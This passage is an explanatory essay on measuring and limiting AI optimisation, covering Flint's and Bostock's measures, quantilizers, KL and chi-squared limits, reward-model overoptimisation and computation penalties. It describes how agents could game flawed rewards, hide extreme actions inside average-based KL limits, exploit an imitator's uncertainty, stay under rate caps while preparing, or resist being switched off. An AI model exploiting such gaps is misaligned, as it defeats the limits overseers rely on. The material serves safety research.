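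A smaller example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess with any positive number up to 15.8 while the program runs, it still arrives at 1.414. Flint writes that any number will do, but from −1 the code he prints settles on −1.414, and from 50 each new guess is further from the answer than the last. The slip doesn't affect the definition, but it shows that one has to check where a basin ends, even for a program of a few lines.

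### Comparing basins, targets and disturbances

The ball and the tree in this table are Flint's examples, and the thermostat, which controls both heating and cooling, follows the same pattern.

| System | Basin | Target | Disturbances it survives | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Anywhere in the valley | The bottom | A push | Turning the ball into a cube |
| Room with a thermostat | 5–35°C | 19–21°C | An open window | Cutting a wire in the thermostat |
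| Tree in fertile soil | A seed or any living tree | A full-grown tree | Losing its leaves, branches or even its trunk | Digging up the roots |

Flint compares systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they survive and how large each can be. Adding a robot whose goal is to have the ball at the bottom makes the first system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also adds weaknesses, because flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the highest point. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if such a tiny change can give it a new target. A thermostat with a dial is close to retargetable, but giving a tree a new target would require new DNA in all its cells.

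Robustness matters for safety because, as one commenter on Flint's essay pointed out, when AI systems come to withstand more disturbances, these may include people trying to switch them off. Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on improbability, doesn't capture robustness. It gives the same score to a system that succeeded because nobody interfered and to one that would have succeeded anyway.

The basin and the target are harder to quantify. Another commenter asked whether a target with one state fewer than the whole space would count as "smaller", and suggested using the ratio of the basin's size to the target's. If a ball can start in any of 1,024 equal patches and always stops in the same one, the ratio is 1,024, or 10 bits. This is Yudkowsky's measure with a baseline spread evenly over the basin, so here too a longer list of possible states raises the score without making the task harder.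 An observer can inflate any system's score by adding variables to its description that always return to zero.

### Whether a rolling ball should count

*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished web page on the same subject, calls Flint's definition "way too lenient". It rejects any notion of optimisation that includes a ball rolling downhill, unless someone can show that the notion is useful. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* counts the ball as optimisation, but grants that people care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, and a rolling ball is neither. Counting the ball seems reasonable for measurement, as long as it gets a low score.

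Kosoy raised a more serious objection in a review of the essay. Mathematicians already call such a target set an *attractor*, and she considers the condition about disturbances redundant, since a system will still reach the target after any push that leaves it inside its basin. She thinks the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards a result without knowing in advance which one it is in. If someone wires a heater backwards, an ordinary thermostat will make a cold room colder, whereas a learning system could discover the mistake. Kosoy argues that a theory of risk that ignores this difference would group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

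The definition can also give different answers for the same object, depending on the description used. Flint says that billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if an observer describes the table only by the speeds of the balls, it fits the definition, because friction takes it from a huge range of states to a single one, with every speed at zero, and an ordinary push doesn't prevent this.

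The test can also miss strong optimisation. A program might find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation, without improving a guess over time. Someone defended the definition by pointing out that the program still passes through a series of states in the computer. But changing one of those states would probably just produce a wrong answer, so the program would look fragile.

### Bostock's measure

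Flint's definition applies to whole systems. Bostock, who posts on LessWrong, has a measure for one component of a system. It uses a *causal network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One chooses an earlier variable p, a later variable f and a component A. The measure compares how far a tiny change in p reaches f when A can respond with how far it reaches f when A does exactly what it would have done without the change:

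$$\mathrm{Op}(A;p,f)=-\log\left|\frac{\partial f/\partial p\ \text{ with } A \text{ responding}}{\partial f/\partial p\ \text{ with } A \text{ fixed}}\right|$$

Suppose we record a heater's output for an hour in a perfectly insulated room with a thermostat. We then start again with the room 1 degree warmer. The thermostat responds, and after an hour the room is only 0.1 degrees warmer than in the first run. If we instead start 1 degree warmer and replay the heater's output from the first run, the room ends a full degree warmer. The ratio of the two final differences is 0.1, which gives −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits, of optimisation. The calculation doesn't require a probability distribution or the thermostat's target temperature.

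Some of the change normally remains. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) argues that typical feedback mechanisms don't keep their variables constant, although people in several fields describe them that way. A component that removed the change completely would get an infinite score. In *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, Bostock jokes that an earlier variable whose influence disappears in this way is the component's "victim".

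A component scores zero if it has no information about the change. For example, a heater that always runs at the same setting scores zero, however hot it makes the room. The measure also can't score a robot that paints every car pink, even though the robot is very effective. The final shade doesn't depend on the original one, whether the robot responds to the car in front of it or repeats the brushstrokes it used on a different car, so the ratio is 0/0.

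Bostock tried the measure on simulated thermostats. In a simple model, doubling the thermostat's strength doubled the score, and large swings in temperature from outside did not change it. When the heater's power was limited, the score was zero while the room was far from the set temperature, because the heater was already running at full power and a slightly colder room got no extra heat.

The thermostat was set to 25 degrees and could change the temperature by 1 degree per unit of time, for 10 units. To count this work, he added up the share of each small difference in starting temperature that the thermostat removed, across all starts from 5 to 45 degrees. Starts between about 15 and 35 degrees all ended close to 25, so the thermostat removed about 20 degrees of variation. The total was 19.96, and halving the thermostat's power halved it. This brings the measure closer to Flint's idea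 of a wide basin, but the observer now has to choose the range of starts.

Bostock also tested the Lorenz system, three linked equations from a simple model of air currents. In one version, all three variables settle at zero, but one variable had a negative score for its effect on the others because its responses made small changes in them larger than if it had stayed on its recorded path. He counts this in the measure's favour, because a system can settle down without its parts optimising one another.

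Negative scores are awkward for a safety limit, though. Suppose an AI builds a hundred factories whenever a price rises by a penny. Because it amplifies a small change so much, its score for the number of factories is far below zero, and a cap on high scores wouldn't restrain it. The ratio itself was also negative for part of one test, which happens when a response overshoots. The formula uses the ratio's absolute value so that it can take a logarithm, but this gives a thermostat that turns +1 degree into −0.1 the same 3.3 bits as one that turns it into +0.1.

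Another version uses the Lorenz system, which is chaotic, so tiny changes grow rapidly. The scores fluctuated wildly and were mostly negative. They still seemed well defined, since a smaller initial change gave similar results. But many real systems are less orderly than a heated room, and a regulator could do little with a score that changes so much from moment to moment.

*Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* tries to extend the measure to handle uncertainty. An agent that removes 80% of any deviation scores log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Bostock first disconnected the agent from the deviation by having it react to an unrelated one of the same typical size. This raised the score to 2.7 bits, because the misdirected corrections added variation. Comparing outcomes for one fixed action at a time brings the score back to 2.3. He notes that the method doesn't yet work for an agent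 with several sets of inputs and outputs, which seems to rule out one that observes and acts repeatedly.

### Finding the boundary of an optimiser

To use Bostock's measure, someone must already have separated the component from its surroundings. Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an *optimising system* as one whose state moves up some ordering, and an *optimiser* as a particular region responsible for that movement. A tree is an optimising system, but Flint argues that nobody can divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. *About this wiki* says that Altair was writing all of Dovetail's pages when they first appeared, so the group's terms aren't a second opinion independent of his.

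In *The optimization toolbox* (2023), another draft, Altair suggests locating an optimiser by breaking parts of a system and seeing what changes. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider gun is a pattern in the game that keeps producing small moving shapes called gliders. His proposed test is to flip each cell in turn, run the game for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. If flipping a cell ruins glider production, that cell is part of the optimiser. Altair had not run this test.

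He recognises that the test can identify the wrong cells. Changing an empty part of the grid might create something that flies into the gun and destroys it, even though the empty cells weren't part of the gun. The test also misses an optimiser with a backup. If the same program runs on two computers and either is enough, destroying one at a time never stops it.

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, gave an example of the opposite mistake. A person would stop earning money if they lost their liver, but it seems absurd to call the liver an optimiser for money. Flint replies that such questions need not have an answer, just as nobody can say whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". He would ask only whether the person and the economy together form an optimising system. Altair sees this as an advantage over methods that imagine the world without the agent, because he suspects they would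 need an "agency detector" to decide what to remove. But a developer who wants to limit an AI needs to know how much of the optimisation comes from the AI, which they could not learn from a score for the whole economy.

Bostock's measure gives that information only in some cases. Suppose the thermostat consists of a sensor, a switch and a heater in a chain. Fixing any one of them stops the whole response, so each scores the full 3.3 bits, and adding the scores would count the same 3.3 bits three times. If two identical thermostats share the work instead, fixing one leaves the other to cut the change from 1 degree to about 0.32. Each then scores 1.7 bits, and the sum is correct. An observer therefore has to know how the parts connect before adding their scores, and must redraw the boundary if a system builds another agent.

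### Choosing the variable and the time span

The choice of variable can reverse a result. The thermostat scores 3.3 bits when the variable is the room's temperature, but minus infinity when it is the amount of gas burned, because gas use responds to the room's temperature only through the thermostat. An observer who measured only gas would conclude that the thermostat amplifies disturbances.

The score depends just as much on the length of time measured. A thermostat that cuts a change to a tenth in one hour cuts it to a hundredth in two, which doubles its score to 6.6 bits. Over a long enough period, every thermostat breaks and every tree dies, so Flint suggests stating a time limit or assuming an outside source of power.

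Dovetail's optimisation power is a rate, so a painter who achieves 3 bits of optimisation in an hour has 24 times the power of one who takes a day to achieve the same amount. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* calls the total number of bits "work". A cap on the rate could miss a system that prepares before it acts. Altair's toolbox describes one agent that temporarily accepts worse states to reach much better ones, and another that shows almost no progress until a sudden rise. Both would stay under a strict cap while they prepared.

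These choices still specify part of a goal, but less than the earlier measures require, because the observer names a variable without having to say which values are good. In Bostock's model with limited power, the score was highest for rooms that started between 24 and 26 degrees, so someone who couldn't see the dial could have worked out that it was set near 25.

Disturbing a system also exposes many goals as contrived. For example, suppose someone claims that some billiard balls were aiming for the exact arrangement in which they stopped. A small push during the next game would send them somewhere else, which is evidence against the claim.

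But the observer has to disturb the right thing. Flint's and Bostock's approaches need a description of the system's states, even though they don't need a stated objective. Someone who tested the hoarding robot only by moving cars would never learn that it replaces missing tins.

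## Limiting departure from a baseline policy

A developer who can't name the variables that an agent steers can still limit how it acts. The developer picks a baseline policy that people trust, such as the way an ordinary painter works, and forbids the agent to depart from it by more than a set amount. The agent may pursue any goal, even one nobody has identified, but it can't rely on actions that the baseline would almost never take. This baseline is a distribution over actions or whole plans, rather than over outcomes like Yudkowsky's.

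### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent in a 2016 paper and called it a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the post that announced her work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. Given a baseline and a fraction q, a quantilizer chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
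2. Starting from the best, it collects actions until their baseline probabilities add up to q. If the last action would push the total above q, it counts only the part that fits.
3. It draws one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it counted.

Suppose the pink-car system from the first section uses a human painter as its baseline, with q = 0.1:

| Plan | Expected utility | Baseline | Quantilizer |
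|---|---|---|---|
| Turn all reachable matter into pink cars | 0.9999 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Three coats and an inspection | 0.99 | 4.9999% | 49.999% |
| Two coats | 0.97 | 20% | 50% |
| One coat | 0.90 | 60% | 0 |
| Leave the car grey | 0 | 15% | 0 |

A maximiser would choose the first plan every time, whereas the quantilizer chooses it once in 100,000 runs. The quantilizer's expected utility is 0.98, compared with 0.78 for the human painter.

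The guarantee follows from the third step. Write B(a) for the baseline probability of an action and P(a) for the quantilizer's. Because the quantilizer divides the counted probabilities by q to make them add up to one, no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier:

$$P(a)\le\frac{B(a)}{q}$$

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

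$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a)$$

so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's. Nobody has to know what the cost is, because the argument works for all of them at once. To bound the risk of a disaster, let c(a) be the probability that action a causes one. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million runs and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand.

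No agent with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. Suppose an agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's for every possible cost function. The cost could be 1 for any single action and 0 for all others, so the agent can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the baseline does. Under those caps, the agent does best by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to raise the probability of the best action to its cap, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one.

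### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the cost is never negative, which excludes good side effects that nobody mentioned. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines this condition by splitting what a designer wants into a stated reward and an unstated one that the agent doesn't see. Suppose that 90% of a painter's plans bring an unstated benefit of 100, perhaps because they keep customers happy, while the other 10% do unstated harm of 900. The average is zero, so the baseline looks harmless. If the harmful plans happen to score highest on the stated reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only those and does unstated harm of 900 every time.

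Carey proves that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the unstated reward has an upper limit. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. MIRI's post mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

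Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of human play and a flawed stand-in reward. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was pinball, where the designer wanted a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers.

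The agents that fully optimised the stand-in reward exploited its flaw in all three games and scored lower on the true reward than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey's quantilizers only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes, because they were neural networks that imitated the best-scoring recordings. The experiments support quantilizing over full optimisation, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitating people.

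### From a ratio to bits

A quantilizer is one way to satisfy a *ratio limit*, under which no action may be more than M times as likely as it is under the baseline. For a quantilizer, M is 1/q. A ratio limit also caps Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits. The following derivation starts from the same inequality as Taylor's guarantee but isn't part of it.

If no action is more than M times likelier, then no outcome is either, because the world responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it. Choose any preference ordering, and count bits from the outcomes that the baseline policy would produce. An earlier section showed that the baseline reaches b bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ. The limited agent therefore reaches b bits with probability at most M × 2⁻ᵇ, and of course never more than 1. Adding up these probabilities over all b gives the highest possible average:

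$$\int_0^\infty \min(1,\,M\,2^{-b})\,db=\log_2 M+\frac{1}{\ln 2}\approx\log_2 M+1.44$$

At M = 100, the average is at most 8.1 bits. The chance of reaching 20 bits is at most 100/2²⁰, or about one in 10,500.

This bound holds for every ordering, including any the agent secretly follows, so it provides the upper limit on steering that MacDermott and colleagues' search for an unknown goal could not. But the bits measure only what the agent adds to the baseline policy, which may itself be skilled.

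Someone also has to make sure that the agent obeys the limit. This is simple for a program that actually draws from a known list. For a language model, a developer can calculate the ratio for any particular answer, because the model gives a probability for each *token* (word or piece of a word) that it writes. But it is impossible to check every answer the model could give.

### Limits on the average

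Developers of language models usually limit the average departure instead, using the KL divergence D(P‖B). This is the average of the logarithm of the ratio P(a)/B(a) over the agent's own actions. Limiting the ratio to 2 keeps the divergence to at most 1 bit, but the reverse isn't true, because a rare action can have an enormous ratio and still add little to the average.

Suppose an event has a baseline probability of 10⁻³⁰, and an agent raises it to 1% while scaling everything else down to 99%. The divergence is

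$$0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{10^{-30}}+0.99\log_2 0.99\approx 0.93-0.01=0.92\ \text{bits}$$

The agent stays within a limit of 1 bit, although it has made the event 10²⁸ times more likely. If the limit instead let the agent at most double the event's baseline probability, that probability could be no higher than 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

Between these two limits lies one based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines as the sum of P(a)²/B(a), minus 1. Squaring makes large ratios count far more than they do in KL divergence. An agent with a ratio limit of 2 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1, so one can compare the three limits directly. The table shows the highest probability that an agent could give to a rare event under each:

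| Limit | Baseline probability 10⁻⁶ | Baseline probability 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Chi-squared of at most 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| KL of at most 1 bit | 6.8% | 1.1% |

The average of Yudkowsky's bits barely reflects this difference. It can't exceed 2.4 under the ratio limit, and a similar calculation gives 3.9 for the KL limit. Two limits can therefore allow about the same optimisation on average but very different risks of a rare disaster.

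### Paying for departures

A developer can also charge the agent for departing from the baseline instead of setting a fixed limit. The agent then maximises

$$E_P[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}D(P\,\|\,B)$$

with the divergence in nats. As *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) explains for language models, the limit and the charge are two forms of one problem, in which β picks a point on the trade-off between reward and divergence. The best policy is

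$$P^*(a)=\frac{B(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a B(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$$

This is because the quantity the agent maximises equals (log Z)/β − D(P‖P*)/β. The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is never positive and is zero only when P = P*.

This formula comes from information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory that Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed by analogy with thermodynamics. An agent starts with a habitual distribution B, and deliberation changes it to P, which subtracts 1/β units of utility per nat of change. The highest value the agent can reach after this subtraction is (log Z)/β, which corresponds to free energy in physics, apart from its sign. With a uniform baseline, the best policy has the same form as the ones MacDermott and colleagues use to predict behaviour, and β plays the same role.

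With β = 4.6, the pink-car system chooses three coats 8% of the time, two coats 29% and one coat 63%. Its expected utility is 0.925, or 0.89 after subtracting about 0.035 for deliberation.

This agent is only 1.7 times as likely as the human painter to turn all matter into pink cars, whereas the quantilizer was ten times as likely. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, so it raises the probability of the top plan as far as it can. The penalised agent also uses the size of the differences in utility, and because 0.9999 is hardly better than 0.99, it has little reason to favour the extreme plan. But its expected utility is also lower than the quantilizer's 0.98.

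Because utilities in this example lie between 0 and 1, the penalty also guarantees that no action becomes more than e^β times likelier than under the baseline policy, which is about 100 times for β = 4.6. This guarantee requires an upper limit on utility, because a high enough utility can make an action likely however small its baseline probability.

### Reward models and best-of-n

To train a language model on human preferences, developers first ask people which of two answers they prefer, over many pairs. They fit a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the language model to get high scores from it. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls a KL penalty the most common way to limit how far the language model exploits the reward model's errors.

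*Best-of-n*, the method from the first section that keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, leaves the language model itself unchanged. The upper bound given there on its KL divergence is exact if there are no ties. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of the baseline's answers that score lower than the chosen one. The best of n draws has probability density n uⁿ⁻¹ at u, compared with 1 for a single draw, so

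$$D=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log(n u^{n-1})\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-n also satisfies a ratio limit. It can choose an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the answer's baseline probability. Choosing the best of eight drafts therefore can't make any draft more than eight times as likely as it is under the baseline policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as the divergence grows. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard because human judgements were too expensive. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised against each smaller model and measured how the large model scored the results.

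The true score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b that depend on the reward model and the method, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

RL is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself step by step. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

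A larger reward model or more data raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger barely changed the divergence at which the true score peaked.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Changes in a language model's style can raise the divergence even when they have nothing to do with the reward, and a very small but well-aimed change can alter the model's behaviour a lot. A cap in nats that is safe for one training method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

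They also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier. The penalty didn't raise the true score the model could reach at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The decline also occurs when developers train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of this direct training.

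### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL limit can protect against a flawed reward depends on how often extreme errors occur, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis of Goodhart's law. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The paper proves that, for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the baseline as close to zero as one likes.

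Suppose the baseline's rewards exceed x with probability x⁻³, for x of 1 or more. Rewards above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that raises that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to its average reward, because 10⁻⁵ times a million is 10. Its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.0003 nats. It could gain the same amount with even less divergence by aiming for still rarer and larger rewards. If such rewards come from errors, the agent earns a very high score while its ordinary behaviour and the real value of its work barely change.

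A ratio limit prevents this. With M = 100, an agent's average reward can be no higher than the average of the top 1% of the baseline's rewards, which is about 7 in this example.

Kwa and colleagues find the opposite when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value. As the developer lowers the KL penalty, the true value under the best policy then rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. The requirement that errors be unrelated to true value is hard to meet in practice, because the answers that a reward model overrates may also be bad ones. Kwa and colleagues think this probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall.

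They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores on random strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings that would get extreme scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a departure of 13.35 nats from the baseline policy and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, so there could still be heavy tails elsewhere.

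The theorem about heavy tails shows only that a bad policy exists within the limit, and training may never find it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked so far. They note that a bounded reward would prevent the catastrophic case. But for a task such as trading shares, where real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, bounding the reward would teach the agent to ignore large losses.

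### Alternatives to KL and recent results

Some researchers have replaced the KL penalty or added to it. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues that uses chi-squared divergence to avoid overoptimisation, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) considers a penalty that sums the KL and chi-squared divergences. A chi-squared term makes it much harder to hide an extreme action in an average, as the table of rare events showed.

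Kwa and colleagues discuss a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to penalise differences from the baseline in how often the agent visits each situation, rather than in its actions. A driver who turns the wheel slightly more than usual at one bend has hardly changed any action, but the car may end up in a river. Comparing situations would detect this, because the baseline never goes there. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when applied to situations.

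Other work asks how much reward a given departure can earn. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact answer for the best penalised policy:

$$E_{P^*}[U]-E_B[U]=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(D(P^*\|B)+D(B\|P^*)\Big)$$

One can check this by averaging log(P*(a)/B(a)), which equals βU(a) − log Z, under each distribution. For the pink-car system, the two divergences sum to 0.65 nats, and dividing by 4.6 gives its gain of 0.14 over the human painter. The gain also depends on how utility varies under the baseline, so a developer can estimate the gain from the baseline's answers before training anything.

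Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the right KL limit to the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a reward model has learned from m comparisons, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a typical prompt, and K is the KL limit in nats, then the gain in true reward is at most

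$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pm)\}}$$

Raising K helps only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. After that, the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors. Ten times as much data justifies raising K by only about 2.3 nats.

They tested this on reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model that stood in for the true reward. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of log m, as predicted, though plain log m fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. The result gives developers a reason for choosing one KL limit over another, but it assumes normally distributed rewards and so doesn't cover heavy-tailed ones, for which a KL limit is least reliable.

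### Repeated decisions

Limiting each decision separately may barely limit a sequence of decisions. Suppose a robot enters a twenty-digit code on a bank vault, and its baseline is to press digit keys at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every step always presses the key it ranks highest. Each press is only ten times as likely as under the baseline, but the full code is 10²⁰ times as likely. The robot therefore opens the vault every time, which random typing would almost never do.

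If each press caused a separate harm, such as wear on the keypad, the total expected harm would still be at most ten times the baseline's. The guarantee fails when harm comes from a combination of steps. According to MIRI's post, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The developer could instead let the robot rank whole sequences and draw one from the best tenth. This restores the limit of 10, but makes the robot much less useful. Suppose a job has twenty independent steps, and the baseline's score on each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the best tenth at every step raises the total score by 35 on average. Choosing from the best tenth of whole sequences raises it by 7.8. If the developer divides the allowance equally among the steps, q is 0.89 for each, and the total rises by only 4.2.

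KL divergence also accumulates, but it adds rather than multiplies. If a language model departs from its baseline by an average of 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens departs by 10 nats in total, about as much as choosing the best of 60,000 drafts. Developers therefore have to state whether a limit applies to a token, an answer or everything an agent does in a month.

### A safe and competent baseline

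All these guarantees are relative to the baseline. If human painters cause a serious accident once in a thousand jobs, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause one on every job without breaking its guarantee.

The baseline also has to be good at the task. For a quantilizer to succeed nearly every time, q can't be much larger than the baseline's own chance of success. Suppose that one in ten thousand plans by human chemists would produce a new drug, and one in a million would cause a disaster. Setting q to one in ten thousand gives a risk of disaster of at most 1%. If only one plan in a million produced the drug, q would have to be one in a million, and the upper limit on the risk would rise to 100%. A baseline of random keystrokes is worse still. Nobody knows what share of the rare strings that achieve something would also be dangerous, so the baseline may look safe only because it achieves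 so little.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, asks where a trusted baseline would come from and how to choose the acceptable risk. It warns that allowing more risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A developer under competitive pressure would be tempted to keep allowing more. The overview also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it modifies itself. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the idea, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

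A baseline learned from human behaviour has another problem, because limited data can't rule out everything that people would never do. The imitator therefore assigns a small probability to many strange actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that an agent can exploit this uncertainty under a KL limit. If the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to something the real painter would never do, a limit of 1 bit lets the agent do it 6.8% of the time, even though the agent's divergence from the real painter would be infinite.

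The paper proposes fixing this with a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a low probability whenever the real person might never take it. If the developer makes the imitator cautious enough, a KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the person. But there may then be no policy that stays close to the imitator, and the agent may have to keep asking a human for help.

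## Penalising computation and gains in ability

A limit on departures from a baseline policy works well only if the policy is both safe and competent, and for many tasks nobody has such a policy. Some researchers would instead let the agent choose any plan but penalise something that tends to accompany strong optimisation. One candidate is computation, because a system usually has to search for an extreme plan before it can carry one out. Another is change in ability, because extreme plans tend to leave a system able to do far more than before, or to use up resources it would need for anything else.

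### A price on thinking

A program's computation happens on a physical chip, which is part of the world that the program acts on. Its utility function can therefore penalise computation, just as it can penalise other physical effects. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, argues that such a penalty could make an agent optimise mildly even though it still maximises expected utility.

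Her example is a machine that sells tickets. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1. The player may buy as many as they like but can cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far shows u, another ticket helps only if it beats u, so the expected gain from buying it is

$$\int_u^1 (x-u)\,dx=\frac{(1-u)^2}{2}$$

The player should stop once the expected gain from another ticket is less than the price c, which happens when u is above 1 − √(2c). They only need to think one ticket ahead, because the expected gain never rises as their best ticket improves.

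| Price of a ticket | Stops above | Tickets bought on average | Average number cashed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

If tickets were free, the player would keep taking them forever, hoping for a perfect 1. If they cost more than 0.5, even the first wouldn't be worth buying. At prices in between, the player behaves like a satisficer, who accepts anything above a threshold, but only because searching costs money.

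The player also behaves exactly like a quantilizer, though Kinniment doesn't make that comparison. At a price of 0.02, the winning ticket is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1, so it is a random draw from the best fifth of all tickets. By Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers, the player is then at most five times as likely to end up with any particular ticket as someone who buys only one. The player averages 3.8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, and cutting the price to a quarter adds one bit.

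The same reasoning applies to the pink-car system. Suppose it draws plans at random, with the same probabilities as the human painter, and each plan it considers lowers its score by 0.01. If it finds a one-coat plan, it keeps searching, because another plan would improve on it by 0.0185 on average. It stops once it finds a two-coat plan, because the expected improvement is then only 0.001. The system turns all reachable matter into pink cars once in 250,000 runs.

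These figures assume that plans arrive at random from a fairly harmless source. A capable planner goes straight to promising ideas, so its first few plans may already be extreme. The figures also depend on the stakes. If the best ticket paid 100 instead of 1, the player could hold out for 98% of the maximum at a price of 0.02, instead of 80%.

Kinniment finds some support for the general idea in living things, for which thinking also takes effort. People often settle for a good enough option when they have many to choose from, and in one experiment people traded off mental effort against physical pain. But she warns that a real agent faces a harder problem than the ticket buyer, because it doesn't know how much further thought would help, and working that out also takes thought. The best response might not be as simple or as safe as satisficing.

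Developers have penalised neural networks for computation for years. In Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, a network controls how long it computes, and training penalises it for taking longer. PonderNet is a later, similar design. In 2025 and 2026, developers also used length penalties to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These penalties are meant to save money and time. If the penalty is too high, a model scores best by stopping early on hard problems. Shorter working doesn't show that a model has become less likely to choose an extreme answer.

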